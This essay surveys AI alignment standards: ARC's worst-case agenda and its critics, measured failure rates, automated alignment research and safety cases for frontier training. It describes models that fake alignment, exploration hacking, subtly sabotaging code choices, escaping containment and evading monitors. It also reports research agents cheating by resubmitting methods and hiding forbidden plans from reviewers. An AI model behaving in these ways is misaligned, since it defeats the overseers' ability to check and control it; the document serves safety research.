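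For a network with a trillion weights, Christiano wants one explanation of roughly the same size that would let the estimator answer typical questions about the network as well as it answers questions about a random network. A very specific question might need extra advice of its own.

### Obfuscated weights

Developers might be unable to catch the harmful model g by examining its weights, because cryptography suggests that the differences between its weights and a safe model's might be impossible to read.

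Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles programs so that they still work, but if two programs of equal length do the same thing, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. ARC describes the result more loosely, as code that reveals nothing about the original algorithm except what it does. Someone reading the ordinary code of a model with a secret password might notice the password check, but they would see nothing useful in the scrambled version.

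The breaker can therefore describe a world in which training scrambles the network's weights in this way. In the worst case, this possibility defeats any method that analyses only the finished weights, though ARC doesn't say that gradient descent is likely to scramble them.

ARC's response is to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms in the weights. Someone who watches a programmer write a password check knows it is there, even if the programmer scrambles the code afterwards. Whenever the model learns a fact, the estimator's advice should come to include it. In ARC's 2021 counterexample, the AI used a fact about transistors that no human knew. If the estimator's advice gained that fact during training, the estimator could account for an attack that depended on it.

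ARC thinks watching the training is necessary and will probably be enough, but the second belief is still a guess. Watching the training could also be expensive, because developers often build new systems on models they have already trained, and nobody can go back and watch that training. They might have to start from scratch, which would make the method much less competitive.

### Treating the data as ordinary

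An estimator also needs information about the inputs the model will receive. Nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC accepts that this has to come from observation. ARC argues that gradient descent has optimised the weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has similarly optimised the inputs. It therefore assumes the worst about the model and uses ordinary statistics for the data, except where someone may have tampered with it.

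Suppose a model fails whenever an input x is above 3, and we know that x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 but not where the curve is centred. If the true centre is 0, the model fails on about 0.135% of inputs. If we estimate this rate by counting failures in 1,000 examples, the error is typically about 86% of the true value. If we instead use the examples to estimate the centre, and then calculate how much of the curve lies above 3, the typical error is about 10%.

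This improvement depends on the shape of the curve. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve implies, the calculation will underestimate the risk, just as Steinhardt and Liang's method gives the wrong answer when its three parts aren't independent. ARC's assumption about data is weakest when other AI systems write many of the inputs, because those systems may be trying to trigger a failure.

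### David Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he described the problems he thought ARC couldn't solve. He gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success and said his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He still thought the work might produce a useful technique.

His biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, which no one can derive from its weights. An explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, it won't reveal any deception behind the good behaviour. He didn't see how ARC could allow the first kind of fact and rule out the second.

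He also doubted that the search for explanations would stay within its budget. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could spend all its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's plans. Some easy explanations are also dangerous, such as "The AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is very competent", which describes both an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the video.

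Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle itself. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore more or less had to believe that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi called this an awkward foundation for an alignment plan.

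One ARC researcher replied that the best reason for the work was a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. After more thought, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right about brute facts, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026. ARC had once been willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about chess. He agreed that this was worrying, since ARC might then have to accept "the model tells the truth" on the same basis. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational, including the value of a queen, and to accept brute facts only about the data. It would also prefer those facts to be simple. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is short to state, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the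 model.

He thought the budget problem had mostly gone away too. The search is supposed to find one explanation for all the structure the model has learned, so it no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. It leaves unimportant details to the estimator, which works them out if it has time.

These replies make ARC's position clearer, but they also make its task harder, as Christiano acknowledged. ARC has now promised to explain more, when Matolcsi had already complained that explaining everything was daunting. Matolcsi thanked him but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. The Hadamard conjecture remains a problem for the principle, although one conjecture without a known explanation isn't a counterexample.

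### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano gave this reply after returning to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

He described the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, so that gradient descent could find both. He gives this less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

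In 2021 he had given a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that nobody could break. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the new one concerns a particular plan with a deadline. He also gave an argument against his choice. In the other 70–80% of worlds, existing methods could work in principle, but AI might still take over because developers apply them badly. Working on ARC's plan does little to prevent that.

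He still reasons about the worst case. He wants a method that would work even if training reliably produced models that only pretend to be aligned, and he contrasts this with approaches that rely on adjusting the details of training to avoid such models. But he is now willing to bet on an uncertain claim about how hard explanations are to find. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

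### What ARC still lacks

ARC lists five ingredients that its plan needs, the last of them optional.

| Ingredient | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of model | One for random multilayer perceptrons often beats sampling by a wide margin |
| A way to spot structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real data | Little concrete work, but the questions are now well defined |
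| A precise measure of good behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part, in the author's view |
| A way to tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons | No precise conjecture, and no clear account of how it would work |

Without the second ingredient, ARC has only an average-case result about networks that nobody would want to use. The author says continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own satisfaction, and that explaining a set of very small ones would be a huge milestone.

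The last two ingredients matter because an estimator only estimates the probability of the event someone specifies. If the owner of the SmartVault asks how likely the camera is to show an empty pedestal, a perfect hack will make the estimate reassuringly low. Christiano suggests asking instead how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless it could do so in a way that no investigation would reveal. To cover that case, developers would need to ask about whatever normally causes the camera to show a diamond, rather than about the picture. He has some ideas about how to define this, but says they are far from complete.

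## Weaker standards based on likely cases, measured failure rates and safety cases

Companies are already releasing very large models, although nobody has an alignment method that meets the worst-case standard. Researchers who reject that standard rely on evidence about how models behave and on arguments that a particular use of a model is safe enough.

### Fixing the failures of current systems

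The simplest alternative is to find and fix what goes wrong in current systems, then do the same with the next ones. The commenter who defended low regret admitted that even low regret is a less useful goal than trying to "solve existing problems and then try the same thing tomorrow".

Steinhardt bases his version on the expectation that "many empirically-grounded assumptions will generalize quite far, all the way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people can). He still sees some value in trying very hard problems. He once entered a contest to build a model that no adversarial input could fool. He failed completely, but thought the time was well spent because of what he learned.

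OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of this approach. While a few people inside the company were using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

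Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, warns that developers who keep patching the latest problem are "sitting on a time bomb". Suppose a model has ten serious flaws and the developers' tests can reveal eight of them. After eight rounds of patching, the model is safer and passes every test, but it still has the two flaws that the tests can't reveal, so the results make it look safer than it is.

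### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's 2025 report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out five assumptions behind a plan that relies heavily on experience with current models.

| Assumption | Consequence for safety work |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's basic methods, such as gradient descent with a great deal of computation | Researchers can develop safety methods on today's models |
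| AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability | People will need help to check its work |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | Safety methods should be ready to use at short notice |
| AI may speed up AI research | Safety research may have to speed up too |
| Ability won't jump suddenly without a large increase in computation or research | Developers can test their methods as models improve |

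Because of the last assumption, Google DeepMind plans for abilities that could appear in the next few generations of models and leaves more distant ones for later. It therefore doesn't require a method to work on arbitrarily capable AI.

If a method that works on one generation of AI has a 95% chance of working on the next, the chance that it works for ten generations in a row is only about 60%. A developer who tests every generation can replace the method when it stops working, but only if the tests reveal the problem and there is enough time between generations. The assumption of gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough time, because AI could speed up research so much that several generations arrive within months.

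The plan has a second line of defence in case training produces a misaligned model anyway. Developers would monitor the model and limit what it can access, so that it can do less harm.

Rohin Shah, one of the report's authors, says his personal plan is to forecast risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. Critics often object that humanity gets only one try. Shah accepts that at some point a method that worked on AI that couldn't take over will have to work on AI that could. But he thinks the gap between those two kinds of AI is much smaller than the gap between today's models and superintelligence.

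A small gap in ability can still cause a large change in behaviour, as with the model that stays honest until it can fool its raters more than 90% of the time. One critic compared AI companies to a charity that hires extremely fast workers, learns that they know when it is testing them, and is reassured when their scores improve. Shah replied that human employees also flatter and mislead their managers, and that companies have ways to deal with this. But he agreed that the evidence so far should provide little reassurance about scheming AI, because current models aren't capable enough for their good behaviour to be much evidence.

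### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

If AI speeds up the development of more capable models, safety researchers may need AI to find fixes just as quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do this.

The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time, including flattering users, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and lying under pressure. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one processor, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. They shared their results and tried again. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or to train on the benchmarks.

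The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest on 60% of questions before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

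According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models using these methods also did better than the original models in almost all tests with Petri, which simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

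The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was unfair to the people, because they had only one attempt and the agents' result was the best of about 150. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

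Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried using a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the two models had similar ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. Sonnet 5 also chose its data using Petri test results, so Petri was the target in this experiment rather than an independent check.

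This is good evidence that AI can quickly fix failures that people have already noticed and know how to measure. It tells us less about egregious misalignment, because a model that strategically deceives its developers would try to do well on the benchmarks. The researchers name several other limits. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to work on. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The methods may also have damaged abilities they did not measure.

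The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The agents often wrote down what they were doing in their reasoning, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. If an agent had tried harder to hide its cheating, it might not have been counted in the 2.4%.

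In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect worse problems when no benchmark can show whether the work is right. Agents that learn to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. Several copies of a model may also miss the same mistake, because they share weights and training data. If three reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes, only one mistake in 1,000 gets past all three when their errors are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same ones. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating.

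### What 10,000 clean tests show

Developers who judge a model by its tests need to know how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each test, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

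By the rule of three, if 10,000 tests produce no failures, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the rate were higher than that, 10,000 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

A failure rate of 0.03% is high for catastrophes, even though it would be low for wrong answers. A model with exactly that rate has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 10,000 uses. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

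The tests also have to be independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each, the model may handle every variation of a scenario in the same way. The 10,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

The rule applies only to inputs like the ones tested. If a share t of the inputs in real use are of some other kind, and we know nothing about how the model handles them, the most we can say is

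overall failure rate ≤ (1 − t) × 0.03% + t

When t is 1%, the limit is about 1.03%, and nearly all of it comes from the untested inputs. Another million tests of the old kind would hardly change the limit. In the SmartVault, the untested inputs include every theft that the test writers couldn't imagine.

The model also has to behave the same way in use as it does in tests. If it can tell tests from real work, a clean record shows only how it behaves during tests. Developers can make tests more realistic and look for signs that a model recognises them, but running more tests doesn't help. This is one reason ARC wants to estimate rare failures from a model's weights instead.

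### When the tests are easier than the job

Researchers can sometimes show that a method's good results depend on easy tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* for methods that try to get accurate answers from a language model on questions people can't answer themselves. ARC studied a similar problem with the SmartVault, but it asked whether methods could fail, whereas Canavan and colleagues measured how badly they did.

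Some of these methods train on easy questions and hope that the model will also be accurate on hard ones, like ARC's baseline. Others use no correct answers at all. One of these, from 2022, reads a model's internal activity after the question "Is this solution correct?" followed by "Yes", and again after the same question followed by "No". It trains a simple formula, called a probe, to turn each reading into a probability of truth, p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No". The training loss is

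(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers, and the second is small when the probe is confident.

A probe that gives 0.95 to one answer and 0.05 to the other has a loss of only 0.0025. If the prompt mentions that someone called Alice thinks the solution is correct, "Yes" and "No" are also opposite answers about her opinion, so a probe that tracks that opinion can have exactly the same loss as one that tracks the truth. This is a small, real example of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

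Canavan and colleagues added such opinions at random to a set of school mathematics problems, so the opinions were unrelated to which solution was correct. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their usual accuracy when the researchers added extra punctuation to a solution, and within two points when they changed its tense.

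In another test, the researchers asked whether public statements, including those by politicians, were factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods also had trouble ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones when malicious examples were rare or absent in training. On this task, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 99% or 100% safe examples in the training set, only one method scored above 0.75. It had learned from a separate set of easy questions, and it reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

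Under the worst-case standard, the method is rejected because a probe could track Alice's opinion, and the other results add nothing. The measurements are more useful to a developer who has to choose a method now. An opinion in the prompt was a much bigger problem than odd punctuation. Combining several probes sometimes helped, but no combination was reliable.

But the researchers could measure accuracy only because they knew the right answers. The methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether an AI is breaking the law in a way people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues point out that a failure on such a question could stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe. The researchers also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they know.

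They designed the tests by thinking about how real tasks might differ from the usual benchmarks, much as a breaker looks for a failure story. But they then turned each story into an experiment and measured the damage, while ARC's breaker can stop once the story is coherent.

### What a safety case has to show

A developer with good test results still has to argue that those results apply to the way people will use the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases could also help AI developers show decision-makers that a system is safe.

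The words "acceptably" and "in a given context" make this a weaker standard than ARC's. A safety case for the SmartVault might cover only one building for a year, with a guard who checks the pedestal every hour, and wouldn't have to cover the same AI running a power station.

The argument in a safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses this structure to decide what to research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) gives an example based on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

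The first claim in his example is that the debate is safe at equilibrium, a point where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy. The debaters should be honest at every such point. Researchers would try to prove this, and one dishonest equilibrium would refute it. This is almost the same as the worst-case standard, but applied to possible equilibria instead of possible worlds. For example, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw in it. Pfau describes work on a version of debate meant to prevent this, but it relies on further assumptions about the arguments.

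The second claim is that training has reached an equilibrium. The proof can't show this, so developers need evidence from the training itself, such as a reward that has stopped rising. But the reward could also stop rising because of exploration hacking, where the model avoids certain actions, so training can't reward them. Pfau suggests making small changes to the weights to see whether the model's performance holds up, and searching its internals for inputs on which it would behave badly. An ordinary average isn't enough for this claim, because the model may be hiding evidence.

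The third claim is about the combined effect of many uses. Each answer from an AI research assistant might be reasonable, but together the answers could steer people away from one line of research or leave openings for a later attack. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 choices between two equally good ways of writing some code, and always picks the one that would make a break-in slightly easier. Checking each choice separately would reveal nothing wrong. Pfau's team has considered training a model so that its choices among good answers look random to a limited set of tests. Cryptographers use a similar idea when they require that no efficient attacker can learn anything from an encrypted message.

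Pfau hopes this mixture of proof and experiment will be more reliable than testing alone and more practical than proving a model safe on every input. He also says researchers are still far from having the theory they need for the second claim.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case written just before release would come too late to prevent harm during training, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

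OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI wants developers to check training data for tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and track whether models recognise tests. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could stop the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time.

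By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and cut its training systems off from the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It was also using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of those systems. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends more on containment and monitoring.

The table shows which claims in a case like this depend on worst-case reasoning.

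| Claim | Useful evidence | Is one counterexample enough to reject the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely makes ordinary mistakes | A measured failure rate | No, if the rate stays acceptable |
| The model won't try to escape | Tests, and study of its internals | Yes, if the case has no other safeguard |
| The model can't escape if it tries | Attacks by people and strong models | Yes, because the model can search for the one gap |
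| Monitors will catch an attempt in time | Staged attempts, including well-hidden ones | No, if other safeguards limit the harm |

OpenAI plans to use several layers of safeguards, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training produces a model that tries to escape, a 10% chance that containment fails and a 10% chance that monitors miss the attempt. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.05%. But a model that tries to escape may also be good at it. If containment and monitoring each fail half the time against such a model, the chance is 1.25%, or 25 times as high. So even developers who think their model probably isn't working against containment and monitoring need to test both as if it were.

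According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines include worst-case stress tests and "pre-mortems", in which people describe in advance how a run could go wrong. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they work by listing risks. A safety case can cover every listed risk well and still miss the one that matters, and a reviewer who follows the argument step by step may not notice what is missing.

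### Judging one method by each standard

The standards differ most when a method passes every test but someone can describe one coherent way it could fail. Suppose a developer trains a reporter for the SmartVault, and it answers correctly about all 10,000 test videos. Nobody can find a contradiction in the breaker's story, in which training has produced a human simulator and the reporter will therefore call the diamond safe whenever a thief uses a hack that people can't detect.

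The developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the story is true. She puts the loss at 2 if it is false and 1,000 if it is true, and will accept a loss of less than 50.

| Standard | Result | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Fails | Look for a better method |
| Average-case | Passes, with an average loss of about 22 | Use the reporter |
| 95% quantile | Passes, because the chance of success is 98% | Use the reporter |
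| 99% quantile | Fails | Reduce the risk first |
| Measured failure rate | Below 0.03% on videos like those tested | Use it for similar videos |
| Fixing observed failures | No failure to fix | Start where mistakes are cheap, and keep looking |
| Safety case | Depends on the setting | Show that the failure won't happen, or won't matter here |

The average-case result depends heavily on her estimates. If the loss in the bad world is 10,000, the average rises to about 202 and the reporter fails. At that loss, it would pass only if the chance of the bad world were below about 0.48%.

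The 10,000 clean tests don't change her 2% estimate, because a human simulator would have passed them all, just as an honest reporter would. She needs an experiment in which the two would behave differently. For example, she could train a smaller reporter with labels from people who see only blurred videos, and keep the clear versions for herself. She could then ask it about thefts that are invisible in the blurred videos and see whether it reports what happened or what the labellers would believe.

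Suppose this experiment would reveal the problem 80% of the time if the story is true, and give a false alarm 10% of the time if it isn't. If the reporter passes, the chance that the story is true falls to

(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45%

With a loss of 10,000, the average is now about 47, so the reporter barely passes. It still fails the worst-case standard because the story remains possible. Someone who only fixes observed failures might never have run the experiment, since no test had shown a failure.

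With a safety case, the developer could also change how she uses the reporter. She could reject any plan that touches the camera, or pay the guard to look at the pedestal every hour. If the guard can reliably tell the diamond from a fake and raise the alarm before a thief gets far, the diamond can be safe even if the reporter isn't honest about undetectable hacks. This wouldn't work for an AI that can do irreversible harm in less than an hour or fool the guard too. The safety case would then have to show that the reporter is honest when nobody can check its answers, and the breaker's story would be a reason to reject that safety case.
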